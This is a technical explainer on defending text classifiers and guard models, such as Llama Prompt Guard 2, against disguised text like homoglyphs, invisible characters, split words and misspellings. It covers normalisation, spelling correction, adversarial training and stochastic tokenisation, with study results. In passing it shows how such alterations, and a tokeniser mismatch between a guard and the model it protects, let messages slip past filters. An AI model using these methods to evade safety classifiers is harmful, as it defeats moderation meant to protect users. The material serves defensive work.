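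## Normalising and correcting text before classification

A developer can leave a subword classifier unchanged and repair altered text before it reaches the tokeniser. For some alterations, this recovers all the lost performance. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) tested a rule-based normaliser on five hate-speech models that had already been trained on examples people wrote to fool such models. The table gives the five models' average scores, in per cent.

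| Alteration | Altered text | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative letters | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Punctuation inside words | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Added spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Split words | 57.2 | 57.5 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The rules worked almost perfectly where each strange character has one obvious original, but did little or nothing where the repair depends on knowing which words exist. They also helped less against people trying to beat them. A team of security testers wrote 98 altered texts, some of them after reading the normaliser's code, and normalising raised the average score only from 39.5 to 41.3.

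All the test data was in English, and Bitton and colleagues give no false-positive rates, so the unchanged score on clean text is weak evidence that a normaliser is safe for a platform with many languages or with posts full of code and formulas.

### One word through five steps

Suppose a post on the cycling forum contains "helmet" with five alterations, more than a real message would usually have. The *h* is a full-width letter (a wide form used in East Asian typography), the first *e* is Cyrillic, an invisible character follows the *m*, the last two letters are swapped, and there are dots between the letters. An invented WordPiece tokeniser splits text at punctuation but doesn't clean it. Its vocabulary contains the single Latin letters, *helmet*, *helm* and *te*, but no Cyrillic or full-width letters. The dots are also tokens, but the table omits them.

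| Step | Text as displayed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | ｈ.е.l.m.t.e | unknown, unknown, *l*, unknown, *t*, *e* |
| 1. Compatibility normalisation | h.е.l.m.t.e | *h*, unknown, *l*, unknown, *t*, *e* |
| 2. Look-alike mapping | h.e.l.m.t.e | *h*, *e*, *l*, unknown, *t*, *e* |
| 3. Removal of invisible characters | h.e.l.m.t.e | *h*, *e*, *l*, *m*, *t*, *e* |
| 4. Repair of spacing | helmte | *helm*, *te* |
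| 5. Spelling correction | helmet | *helmet* |

The order of the steps matters because each relies on the one before. A spelling corrector can't look up a word that is still split into six parts, and a rule for rejoining letters may fail if one of them has an invisible character attached.

### Compatibility normalisation

Unicode has separate codes for many versions of the same letter, such as full-width, circled and bold mathematical forms. NFKC, one of the four forms in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), turns these into the ordinary letter. It first replaces every character that has a listed decomposition, then puts any accents in a fixed order, and then recombines letters and accents where a combined character exists. The tokeniser then produces the same tokens as it would for ordinary letters. Altıntaş and colleagues attributed XGLM's small loss on styled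 text to Unicode normalisation.

NFKC leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged because Unicode lists no decomposition for it. Unicode treats two characters as equivalent only if they represent the same abstract character, and the Cyrillic "а" and Latin "a" are different characters that look alike. NFKC does convert the ohm sign to the Greek letter omega, because Unicode treats those two as the same character.

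NFKC removes some distinctions that carry meaning. It changes 10² to 102, and it turns a script *H* that stands for one quantity in an equation into a plain *H* that may stand for another. The Unicode Consortium warns developers not to apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text and advises that it best suits restricted uses such as identifiers. NFKC leaves most program code unchanged because it never alters ASCII characters. The result for an existing character also stays the same in every later version of Unicode, so an update won't change what a trained classifier receives.

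### Look-alike characters

A developer needs a table of lookalike characters to convert the Cyrillic letter. The usual one, confusables.txt, is part of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a standard for detecting deceptive text. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a blog post by a software developer writing as paultendo, compares the table with NFKC using Unicode 16.0 data. About 1,400 of the table's roughly 6,565 entries map one character to a Latin letter or digit. NFKC already handles more than half of those, leaving about 600.

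The two methods give different results for 31 characters. The long s of 18th-century printing (ſ) looks like an *f*, so the table maps it to *f*, while NFKC correctly makes it an *s*. NFKC should come first, because a program that used the table first would turn "teſt" into "teft".

The standard warns against using the table to rewrite identifiers, and paultendo recommends rejecting a username that contains a look-alike. A platform can't reject every message that contains a Cyrillic letter, so a content classifier has to work on a converted copy. Converting every look-alike would ruin text in other scripts. The Russian word "сор" (litter), whose letters all look Latin, would become "cop". A safer rule converts a letter only if the same word also contains Latin letters. This spares ordinary Russian, but it misses disguises that don't mix scripts within a word. It can also damage scientific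 terms that combine Greek and Latin letters.

Look-alikes made of several characters need a separate list of replacement rules, such as turning "/\\" into "A" and "()" into "o". The second rule would change the code "print()" to "printo".

Look-alike tables also change over time. ICU, a widely used Unicode library, doesn't guarantee that its look-alike conversion stays the same between releases, as paultendo notes in *confusable detection without nfkc*. A developer should therefore use the same release for training and deployment.

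### Invisible characters and spacing

NFKC does not remove zero-width spaces, which are invisible but can split a word in two or make it unknown to the tokeniser. Deleting them restores the original segmentation. Deleting related characters can damage legitimate text, because correct Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner and the zero-width joiner joins the parts of family emoji. Deleting such characters only between two Latin letters avoids most of this damage.

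Repairing visible gaps is less reliable. One rule joins neighbouring single letters, so "h e l m e t" becomes "helmet". If the writer put the same space between words as between letters, it also joins the words, so "a h e l m e t" becomes "ahelmet". It would also change "the x y z axes" to "the xyz axes" and join a person's initials. Bitton and colleagues limited the errors from their punctuation rule by leaving a word unchanged if it contained few extra marks or looked like a web address.

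Neither rule helps with a word split into longer parts, such as "hel met". Joining the parts requires a dictionary, and even then the program has to guess, because "out side" may be a split word or two correct ones.

### Spelling correction before large language models

A dictionary alone often isn't enough to choose between corrections. In "the back wheet is bent", "wheet" is one letter away from "wheel", "wheat" and "sheet". In *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) used the neighbouring words to choose the correction.

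Their program treated any word outside its vocabulary as an error and listed the valid words that needed the fewest edits. Each word had a vector learned from Wikipedia and adjusted to the kind of text in question. For each candidate, the program measured how closely a weighted sum of the neighbouring words' vectors could match the candidate's own vector. It did this with one, two, three and four words on either side, and gave the nearest words the most influence:

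total distance = *d*₁ + *d*₂/2 + *d*₃/3 + *d*₄/4

The program chose the candidate with the smallest total. On comments with artificial misspellings, it restored 84.0% of the altered words, compared with 71.3% for the best of three existing spelling checkers. On spam emails, it restored 78.6%. Misspellings had cut a simple spam filter's accuracy from 98% to 72%, and the program recovered more of that loss than the three existing checkers.

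Results on real misspellings were mixed. Gong and colleagues corrected 571 tweets and ran a hate-speech classifier on them. Recall on racist tweets rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, but the F1 score for sexist tweets fell from 0.701 to 0.692. One reason was that the program miscorrected abbreviations, such as changing "nsw", probably New South Wales, to "new".

Names and dialect spellings carry the same risk because dictionaries often omit them. On the cycling forum, a corrector could cause a false positive by changing "selling this bike for Helmut" to "selling this bike for helmet". A corrector that changes only unknown words also misses code words and sound-alikes that are real words, such as "knight".

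### Facebook's Continuous Word2Vec pipeline

A later pipeline from Facebook avoided choosing a correction at all. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, wanted to detect posts that beg for likes and shares. They first applied two rules, one to remove characters inserted between letters and one to map look-alikes. They then represented each remaining word by its similarity to about 385 reference words:

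similarity = length of the shorter word ÷ number of single-letter edits between the two

For identical words, the similarity is twice the word's length, so the reference word "helmet" has a similarity of 12 to itself. The misspelling "helmte" needs two edits, so its similarity to "helmet" is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. A small network converted the list of similarities into a vector of 200 numbers, after being trained to predict neighbouring words as in the older Word2Vec method. The network therefore received similar inputs for words with similar spelling, whether or not they had occurred in training.

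The researchers altered every word longer than two letters in their test posts and compared several classifiers. The figures are AUC-ROC scores, for which random guessing gives 0.5. FastText, the comparison method, builds word vectors from short sequences of letters.

| Classifier | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous Word2Vec with both rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
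| BERT with both rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText with both rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |

Continuous Word2Vec lost the least, but FastText with the same rules was better on both original and altered posts. Most of the benefit came from the rules, which raised FastText's result on altered posts by 0.116 without lowering its result on the originals, all of which were in English. The new vectors also had trouble distinguishing real words with similar spelling. Bhalerao and colleagues note that "probable" and "provable" would probably receive the same list of similarities.

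### Correction by language models

Language models can now do what both designs do, because they can infer a disguised word from its spelling and context together. In *ReCAST*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) at the telecoms company China Unicom measured what this adds to a classifier for Chinese text messages. They sorted 1,000 real messages into fraud, gambling, pornography and harmless. The three systems in the table all use Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model.

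| Method | Accuracy | Risky messages caught | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the original | 75.8% | 79.2% | 0.67 s |
| Restore the text, then classify it | 83.4% | 86.2% | 1.42 s |
| Learn to restore in training, classify the original | 86.6% | 89.5% | 0.71 s |

Correcting the text first caught 7 more risky messages in every 100, but doubled the delay. The third system, ReCAST, did better without a correction step. It learned in training to mark the disguised phrases, name the kind of disguise and write out the restored text, but it outputs only a label in operation. Huang and colleagues point out that a separate correction step passes its mistakes on to the classifier, which may be why the two-step system came second.

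Huang and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate, but their figures imply that it was at most about 22%. About 750 of the 1,000 messages were risky, and ReCAST labelled 89.5% of those, or 671, as risky in some way. It classified 866 messages correctly in total, so at least 195 of these were harmless. That leaves at most 55 of the 250 harmless messages wrongly labelled as risky. The true rate could be far lower, but a developer would need to know it before using the system.

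The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which helped produce the training data, classified 92.2% of the messages correctly from the original text. A model of that size may not need a separate correction step, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and is too expensive to run on every text message. The results come from one company's private data in one language, so they don't show how much correction would help in English.

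Classification scores can also hide bad corrections, because a classifier may label a text correctly even when the text was restored wrongly. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* includes a separate task in which a model restores disguised harmless text. A developer can use a test like this to measure how often a corrector changes the meaning of permitted messages.

### Llama Prompt Guard 2

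For Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta changed the tokeniser instead. The product is a pair of small models that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to override a language model's instructions. Meta writes in the model card for *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* that it refined the tokenisation to resist "whitespace manipulations and fragmented tokens".

The card doesn't explain the change, and the accompanying paper, *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), calls it a "hardened tokenization mechanism" without describing an algorithm. The mechanism might remove spaces, join fragments or do something else, so other developers can't copy it from the description.

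On Meta's private English test, the larger model's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 97.5%, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. Meta, like Chennabasappa and colleagues, attributes the improvement to a new loss function that penalises certain overconfident scores on harmless prompts. Meta also added training data and narrowed the task to explicit jailbreaks. Chennabasappa and colleagues report no result for the tokeniser change alone.

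The 97.5% therefore does not measure how well the new tokenisation handles altered text. Measuring that would require testing the same model with the old and the new tokeniser, on prompts with and without changed spacing. Both generations of the 86-million-parameter model took 92.4 milliseconds per prompt, so the change did not measurably slow processing.

### Scoring the original, the normalised text or both

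With any of these repairs, the classifier can score the original message, the normalised one or both. Scoring only the original avoids any damage from normalising, but the classifier must detect every disguised term without that help and may flag harmless messages for their odd characters. Scoring only the normalised text recovers many disguised terms, but it adds false positives such as the Helmut post and discards information from the original.

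A system that scores both can flag a message if either score passes the threshold. This catches everything that either version would catch, but it also combines their false positives. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 permitted posts in their original form and 130 after normalising, with 80 posts in both groups. The combined system wrongly flags

100 + 130 − 80 = 150

posts, or 1.5%. Suppose it also catches 600 of 1,000 altered prohibited posts in their original form and 800 after normalising, with 570 in both groups. Its combined recall is

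(600 + 800 − 570) ÷ 1,000 = 83%

The combined system has 3 points more recall than a classifier run on normalised text alone, but its false-positive rate is 0.2 points higher. To compare the options fairly, the developer should raise the thresholds until each has the same false-positive rate. The combined system may then catch fewer posts than the classifier run on normalised text alone.

A classifier can instead receive both versions in a single input and learn when to rely on the correction. Similarly, *ContiGuard* (2026), a method for detecting disguised toxic text, uses a language model to suggest what the altered text may originally have meant and to list possible signs of toxicity. It adds these notes to the text without replacing it, so the classifier still has the text as written if a suggested meaning is wrong. The disadvantages are a longer input and an extra model call.

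On most platforms, a developer can convert decorative letters and remove invisible characters between Latin letters in all text before scoring, because these steps rarely harm ordinary messages. Joining letters and correcting spelling involve guesses, so it is safer to apply them to a second copy that the classifier scores alongside the first. The classifier should be trained on text prepared in the same way, as in the work of Bhalerao and colleagues, who applied their rules to both training and test posts.

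### When the guard and the protected model read different text

To be useful, a guard model must also interpret a message about as well as the language model it protects, but the two often have different tokenisers. For example, Meta built Prompt Guard 2 on Microsoft's DeBERTa models, while the model it protects could be any chat model.

In a second experiment, Bitton and colleagues found that the same alterations affected models very differently. They gave the same altered texts to five models that judge whether one statement follows from another. Invisible characters lowered RoBERTa's score from 62.1% to 35.5%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. BERT's score stayed at 53.8%, probably because its tokeniser deletes such characters before splitting the text. Decorative letters lowered BERT's score to 36.4%, but the score of ALBERT, a smaller related model, fell only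 from 63.0% to 62.3%.

If the guard processes text like RoBERTa and the protected model processes it like BERT, invisible characters can make a message unintelligible to the guard while leaving it clear to the protected model. Differences in ability have the same effect, since a large chat model can often recognise a badly misspelled word that a small guard can't. The opposite mismatch causes false positives, when a guard with a good normaliser blocks a garbled message that the protected model could not have interpreted.

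Giving the chat model and the guard the same normalised text removes differences caused by preparation, but it also changes users' requests. A user who asks for help correcting the spelling in a letter would get no useful help if a normaliser had already corrected it. A user who asks about 10² would get an answer about 102. It is usually better to apply only the safest repairs to the text both models receive, and to make the remaining repairs only in the guard's copy.

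A developer can measure the remaining gap by asking the protected model to restate a set of altered messages in plain words, then calculating the share of prohibited messages that it restates correctly but the guard fails to flag. Messages that neither model can interpret may also lower the guard's recall, but they matter much less.

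## Training on altered text and varied segmentations

A developer can also train the classifier to handle disguised words that no normaliser has repaired. One way is to alter the characters in the training text, so that some of the cycling forum's prohibited posts contain "helmte" or "hemlet" but keep their label. The other is stochastic tokenisation, which keeps the characters but varies how the tokeniser splits them, so that the model sometimes receives *helmet* and sometimes *hel* + *met*.

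### What each method can teach

Training on misspelled posts exposes the model to wrong letters and the unusual tokens they produce. Varying the segmentation produces unusual tokens while the spelling stays correct, so the two methods should help with different failures.

| Failure | Training on altered text | Stochastic tokenisation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling in unfamiliar tokens | Helps indirectly | Helps |
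| Misspelling that keeps some familiar pieces | Helps | May help |
| Misspelling that keeps no familiar piece | Helps if training included similar ones | Little reason to expect help |
| Look-alike characters | Helps if training included them | Little reason to expect help |
| New code words | No help | No help |

The candle-making forum shows why varied segmentation may help with some misspellings. When "candlemint" had its own token, the piece *mint* gained nothing from the 100 advertisements, and the misspelling "candelmint" scored −2.12. Suppose the tokeniser now splits the name into *candle* + *mint* in half of the advertisements. *Mint* then occurs in 55 prohibited and 49 permitted posts, and its weight rises to

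ln(56/50) = 0.11

which is just enough to flag the misspelled advertisement. The whole word still occurs in 50 prohibited posts and one permitted post, so it keeps a weight of ln(51/2) = 3.24. But "peppermint" also rises to 0.11, and a classifier that only adds up weights would now wrongly flag harmless posts about it.

### Retraining toxicity classifiers

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos ran an early test of training on altered text in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2020). They used a separate set of comments to list 50,000 words associated with toxicity. In the test comments, they then scrambled those words, inserted look-alike characters or substituted similarly spelled words. They also padded the comments with repeated harmless phrases. Ten people rated the toxicity of original and altered comments, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two.

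These changes cut the recall of a logistic regression classifier by 58% on Wikipedia comments. BERT lost about a third of its recall there and more than half on tweets, where recall fell from 0.72 to 0.34. The researchers then applied the same kinds of changes to the training comments. The table shows BERT's results on Wikipedia comments, with precision calculated from the published F1 score and recall.

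| Training text | Test text | AUC-ROC | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.974 | 0.685 | 0.914 | 0.55 |
| Clean | Altered | 0.901 | 0.596 | 0.604 | 0.59 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.940 | 0.614 | 0.765 | 0.51 |
| Altered | Clean | 0.968 | 0.653 | 0.904 | 0.51 |

Recall on altered comments rose by 16 points, but precision fell by about 8, so part of the gain came from flagging more comments overall. Retraining recovered slightly more than half of the loss in AUC-ROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On clean comments, the retrained model was a little worse on every measure.

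Kurita and colleagues suggest that the recovery may have been incomplete because the same typing error can change the pieces of two words in completely different ways, which could leave the model with no regular pattern to learn. Another weakness is that the developer has to guess which words people will disguise.

As an alternative, they used a denoising autoencoder, a model that learns to recover original text from damaged text. They altered 70% of the words in a large collection of web text and comments, and trained a small transformer to restore each word from its letters and its neighbours. The transformer builds each word's vector from characters, so it has no subword vocabulary. They then used its internal vectors as input to a toxicity classifier. The developer doesn't need a list of toxic words for this method, but does need to know the likely kinds of alteration.

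On Wikipedia comments with changed letters but no padding, the classifier built on the autoencoder lost 28% of its recall and BERT lost 33%. After both had also trained on altered comments, the losses were 21% and 24%. BERT did better on padded comments. Averaging the two models' scores gave a recall of 0.799 on comments with both kinds of change, compared with 0.765 for BERT alone. However, every altered test comment contained the same kinds of change that the autoencoder had trained on.

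### Near-zero error rates in MTTM

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, report a much more complete recovery. Their tool performs metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's output stays the same after a change to the input that shouldn't affect it. They fine-tuned BERT to detect abusive tweets, generated altered versions of abusive tweets, and collected 300 that the model missed. They then added these to the training data, labelled as toxic, and retrained the model. The table shows the percentage of test cases the model got wrong.

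| Alteration | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Visually similar characters | 71.3 | 0.0 |
| Spaces inside words | 71.3 | 2.0 |
| Swapped letters | 45.6 | 3.0 |
| Sound-alike words | 62.5 | 3.1 |
| Words in another language | 76.2 | 5.9 |
| Combinations | 81.4 | 3.5 |

Adding just 300 examples, about 2% of the training set, seems to have solved the problem, and accuracy on the original test set fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%.

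However, the same program generated the training and test cases, and for most kinds of alteration it changed only the 20 words most typical of the dataset. Ten kinds of alteration applied to 20 words give 200 combinations. Some combinations have several variants, but the 300 examples could still have covered many of them. The model may have memorised particular altered words without getting better at recognising new ones.

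A second problem is that all 300 added examples were labelled toxic, so the model could have learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of abuse. That shortcut would also bring the error rates close to zero, and a test set of ordinary tweets would hardly reveal it. The study lacks a test of the false-positive rate on harmless tweets with the same alterations. A developer who copies this method should add altered but permitted messages to both the training data and the test set.

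### Alterations that were absent from training

A fair test of generalisation leaves some kinds of alteration out of training, as Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did with classifiers for spam text messages in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. Training on altered messages gave almost complete protection against unseen alterations similar to those in the training data, but left a substantial gap for alterations that work differently, especially look-alike characters.

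Tokenisation may explain this. A model trained on words with missing letters has already seen many words broken into short Latin pieces, and swapped letters produce more such pieces. But a Cyrillic letter produces tokens that may never have appeared in those training messages. Look-alike letters are also among the easiest alterations to normalise, so a developer can convert them by rule and use the altered training examples for misspellings that rules can't repair.

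Salman and colleagues also combined several classifiers with different designs and tokenisers, including one trained on altered messages, because a disguise that breaks a word into useless pieces in one vocabulary may leave it readable in another. The best protection came from flagging a message even when only a minority of the classifiers labelled it spam. This also produced more false positives, so Salman and colleagues recommend different settings for bank messages and passcodes than for mostly marketing traffic.

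Classifiers seem to cope better with heavier alteration of a kind they were trained on than with an unfamiliar kind. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, among HateBERT models trained on a single level of difficulty, those trained on text with only two alterations per example did best, and their training generalised to more heavily altered text. Models trained on all levels together did better still.

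*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested a similar approach with a linear probe. Typos, changed capitals and changed final punctuation each occurred in training with a probability of 0.5, which produced random combinations. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe's recall on the individual kinds of change was between 93.8% and 98.0%. A shortfall of up to four points remained, even though training had included every kind.

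*ContiGuard* fine-tunes a classifier on one kind of alteration and tests it on the other eight in its dataset. Developers can repeat this stricter test, training on each kind in turn, to see which ones need their own training examples.

### Recent guard models

Developers of guard models now routinely train on altered text. *AprielGuard* (2025), for example, describes training data with random character changes, typing errors and digits in place of letters. The data also includes paraphrases, which don't depend on spelling. Because the training combines all of these, it is impossible to tell how much any one of them contributed.

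In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe in more detail a 0.6-billion-parameter guard for Russian and English. They paired harmful examples with harmless ones on the same subject where they could, such as drugs and pharmacology, and applied eight kinds of alteration to both. This should prevent the shortcut that may have inflated the MTTM results. The table compares their guard with two versions of Qwen3Guard on Russian requests.

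| Guard model | Clean: false positives | Clean: missed | Altered: false positives | Altered: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6 billion | 2% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 0.6 billion | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed fewer altered requests than the Qwen3Guard model of the same size, at nearly the same false-positive rate. Its training data was also more heavily Russian, so the improvement can't be attributed to the alterations alone. The larger Qwen3Guard missed slightly more altered requests than HiveTraceGuard-Pro but produced far fewer false positives.

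False positives still rose on altered text when the training data included altered examples of both classes. The rate was 1.6% on clean requests but 26% on text typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language, which replaces nearly every letter, even though training had included this alteration. The model may have learned to recognise the alteration as a disguise without learning to decode it, but confirming this would require testing whether the model can restore the original text.

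Five of the eight test alterations also occurred in training. The three new ones were converting text to lower case, converting it to capitals and rewording it informally, so the test provides little evidence about performance on unfamiliar characters or spellings. Oblakov and colleagues also used this test set to make decisions during development, which may have favoured their model.

### Three ways to vary segmentation

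Subword regularisation, which Kudo introduced together with the Unigram tokeniser, draws a segmentation at random according to its probability. To make unusual segmentations more frequent, it raises each probability to a power *α* between 0 and 1:

chance of choosing a segmentation = its probability^*α* ÷ sum of all candidates' probabilities^*α*

Suppose the three most probable segmentations of "helmet" are *helmet* with probability 10⁻⁵, *hel* + *met* with 10⁻⁸ and *helm* + *et* with 10⁻¹⁰. With *α* = 1, the tokeniser chooses the whole word 99.9% of the time. With *α* = 0.2, it chooses the whole word 74% of the time, *hel* + *met* 19% and *helm* + *et* 7%.

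BPE-dropout, which Provilkov and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes a BPE tokeniser randomly skip merges. Suppose the tokeniser normally builds "helmet" by joining *h* to *e*, *he* to *l*, *m* to *e*, *me* to *t*, and finally *hel* to *met*. If it skips the last merge, it produces *hel* + *met*. If it skips the merge of *me* and *t*, it produces *hel* + *me* + *t*, because the last merge can't happen without *met*.

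*StochasTok* (2025) presents a method that works with any tokeniser. It starts from the canonical segmentation and then repeats two steps.

1. Pick one of the current tokens at random.
2. Replace it with two vocabulary entries that spell the same string, if such a pair exists.

One round might split "helmet" into *hel* + *met*, and another round might give *hel* + *m* + *et*. The developer sets the number of rounds as a proportion of the message's length in tokens, so with a proportion of 0.1, a 50-token message gets five rounds.

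BPE-dropout is harder to control. In Steger and colleagues' example sentence, skipping merges with a probability of 0.1 added fewer than one split on average, while a probability of 0.5 added 22, with a range from 6 to 44. A developer who uses it should count the splits it produces on the platform's own messages before choosing a probability.

### Accuracy with varied segmentations

Steger and colleagues tested stochastic tokenisation in pre-training, in fine-tuning, and in the examples given in a prompt. Most of their tests used a set of questions about letters, such as which of four words contains the most *t*s.

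For the main fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 10,000 such questions. In the stochastic versions, the model saw each question in ten random segmentations. The researchers compared StochasTok with their own methods, including Uniform-K, which is equally likely to pick any segmentation with a chosen number of splits. They tested each model on canonical segmentations and on segmentations drawn at random from all possible segmentations.

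| Segmentation in fine-tuning | Splits per token | Accuracy, canonical | Change with random segmentation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |
| Random, any number of splits | varies | 92.8% | +6.0 |

One added split for every two tokens was enough to remove almost all of the loss. Accuracy on canonical text hardly changed, and with 500 test questions, the differences of one or two points could be chance. The model trained on fully random segmentations did better on them than on canonical text, perhaps because short tokens make it easier to count letters. Stochastic fine-tuning adds no computation when the classifier is in use, because the tokeniser then returns the canonical segmentation.

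Stochastic fine-tuning also made the models' internal vectors for different segmentations of a word more similar, especially in the later layers, while ordinary fine-tuning did not. *StochasTok* reports the same kind of similarity in models pre-trained with its method.

Unusual segmentation lowered accuracy much less on questions about meaning than on questions about letters. Without fine-tuning, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 83.8% of the letter questions correctly when given ten solved examples. Adding about three extra splits per token in the question lowered this to 72.3%. On six general benchmarks of science and everyday reasoning, the same splits lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 5.2 points. Splitting the solved examples in the same way recovered most of the loss on letter questions, raising accuracy to 80.7%, but made only a modest difference on the general benchmarks.

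The 29.8-point loss therefore probably overstates how much a content classifier could gain from stochastic fine-tuning. However, the smaller losses come from a larger model with frozen weights, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of clean examples may make a model less tolerant of unusual segmentations. None of these experiments involved fine-tuning a moderation classifier to test this.

Stochastic pre-training was less attractive because it made the model worse at predicting normal text. When Steger and colleagues pre-trained a 50-million-parameter model with 0.5 splits per token, its perplexity on normal text (a measure of how poorly a model predicts, where lower is better) rose from 29.8 to 53.1. The model had been trained to predict unusual token sequences as well as to read them. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the developer can vary how the input is split and leave the expected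 answer unchanged. For a guard model that replies with one word, the developer would split tokens in the message but not in the answer, "safe" or "unsafe".

### The worst segmentation

A model may do well on random segmentations and still fail on a few bad ones. To test this, the researchers started from the canonical segmentation and repeatedly made the small change that most favoured a wrong answer. This reduced the canonically trained Llama's accuracy on letter questions from 94% to 6.1%. After Uniform-K fine-tuning, accuracy under the same procedure was 69.6%. Ordinary users can't choose a segmentation, so these figures are a stress test of the model, not an estimate of how many messages would evade a filter.

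The uniform methods generally did better than StochasTok in this test. StochasTok differs from them in two ways. It favours some segmentations over others, because it picks a token and then one of that token's possible splits. If one token has a single possible split and its neighbour has four, StochasTok chooses the single split half the time and each of the four an eighth of the time. It also can't produce some segmentations. For example, the vocabulary contains *re*, *vol* and *ution*, which together spell "revolution", but it contains neither *revol* nor *volution*, so no series of two-way splits can produce those three pieces.

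Steger and colleagues tested these two explanations separately. They added three-way splits to StochasTok, which widened the range of segmentations it could produce but left their probabilities unequal. They also restricted a uniform method to the segmentations that the original StochasTok can produce. The wider range made models more robust in the harder versions of the search, while sampling uniformly within the original range made no significant difference. In the easiest version, all the methods did about equally well. Uniform sampling therefore seems to help mainly because it exposes the model to segmentations that StochasTok never produces.

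### Varied segmentations and misspelled terms

Nearly all of these experiments changed the tokens but not the string, so the results do not show that stochastic tokenisation helps a classifier catch misspelled terms. A model can learn that *hel* + *met* means "helmet" and still not recognise "hlemet".

The helmet example gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. Segmentation lowered recall by about 0.15 there, so training that made the classifier completely insensitive to segmentation might raise recall on misspelled posts from 0.60 to about 0.75.

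In one experiment, Steger and colleagues tested their 50-million-parameter models on altered strings, using the TokSuite questions with canonical segmentation. Stochastic pre-training raised accuracy on text with neighbouring-key typos from 29% to 41%, but lowered it on contractions from 59% to 41% and on abbreviations from 38% to 27%. Overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 36.2%. The typo figures correspond to 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, so the gain could easily be chance, and models this weak are a poor guide to how a working classifier would perform.

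A developer could test whether stochastic tokenisation helps by fine-tuning the same classifier with and without it, using only clean text, and comparing recall on misspelled messages at the same false-positive rate. If recall doesn't improve, the developer can train on altered text instead.

### Choosing the share of altered text

Alterations in the training data should resemble those on the platform. For MTTM, annotators read 2,000 English and Chinese messages, judged 1,476 of them toxic, and found that 121 of the toxic messages (8%) had been deliberately altered. Sound-alikes were the most common method, at 36% of the altered messages, followed by abbreviations at 16%, words from another language at 15%, look-alikes at 12% and swapped letters at 4%. Training data with only random typos would not have covered most of these alterations. The proportions will differ elsewhere, so a developer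 should collect a similar sample from their own platform.

Published training methods vary widely in how much text they alter. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) alters about 10% of the characters in 30% of its training emails.

How much clean accuracy falls depends on the data as well as the share of adversarial examples in training. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa on three clean examples for each adversarial one. On Jigsaw's comments, clean accuracy fell by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. Switching off two attention heads (components that pass information between positions) gave similar accuracy on the adversarial examples and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. On ToxiGen, another toxicity dataset, training on adversarial examples was by far the best method and raised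 the two models' accuracy on them by 45.3 and 58.9 points.

No published share will therefore suit every classifier, so the developer has to train several versions with different shares of altered text and compare them. Each version should use the same original messages and the same amount of training, and alter prohibited and permitted messages at the same rate. The developer should discard alterations that turn one real word into another, since a typo can make a permitted drug name look like a prohibited one. The developer should also leave one kind of alteration out of training.

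Suppose four versions give these results, each with a false-positive rate of 1% on clean permitted messages.

| Share of training text altered | Recall, clean | Recall, kinds in training | Recall, kind left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| 10% | 95% | 80% | 62% |
| 30% | 94% | 86% | 63% |
| 60% | 90% | 87% | 62% |

If people disguise 8% of prohibited messages, all in ways that the training covers, the version with 10% altered text has the highest overall recall:

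0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 80% = 93.8%

The version trained with 30% of its text altered reaches 93.4%. If people disguise 40% of prohibited messages, it overtakes the 10% version, scoring 90.8% against 89.0%. Altering 60% of the training text is worse than altering 30% in both cases, because it gains one point on altered messages but loses four on clean ones.

The difference in clean recall between the 10% and 30% versions is one point, or ten messages in a test with 1,000 prohibited ones. Two training runs on the same data can differ by that much, so the developer should train each version from several random starting points before choosing. The developer should also set a separate limit on the false-positive rate for altered permitted messages. If the 30% version wrongly flags 6% of them and the 10% version flags 2%, the 30% version's higher recall may not justify the extra false positives on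 a platform where most misspellings are accidental.
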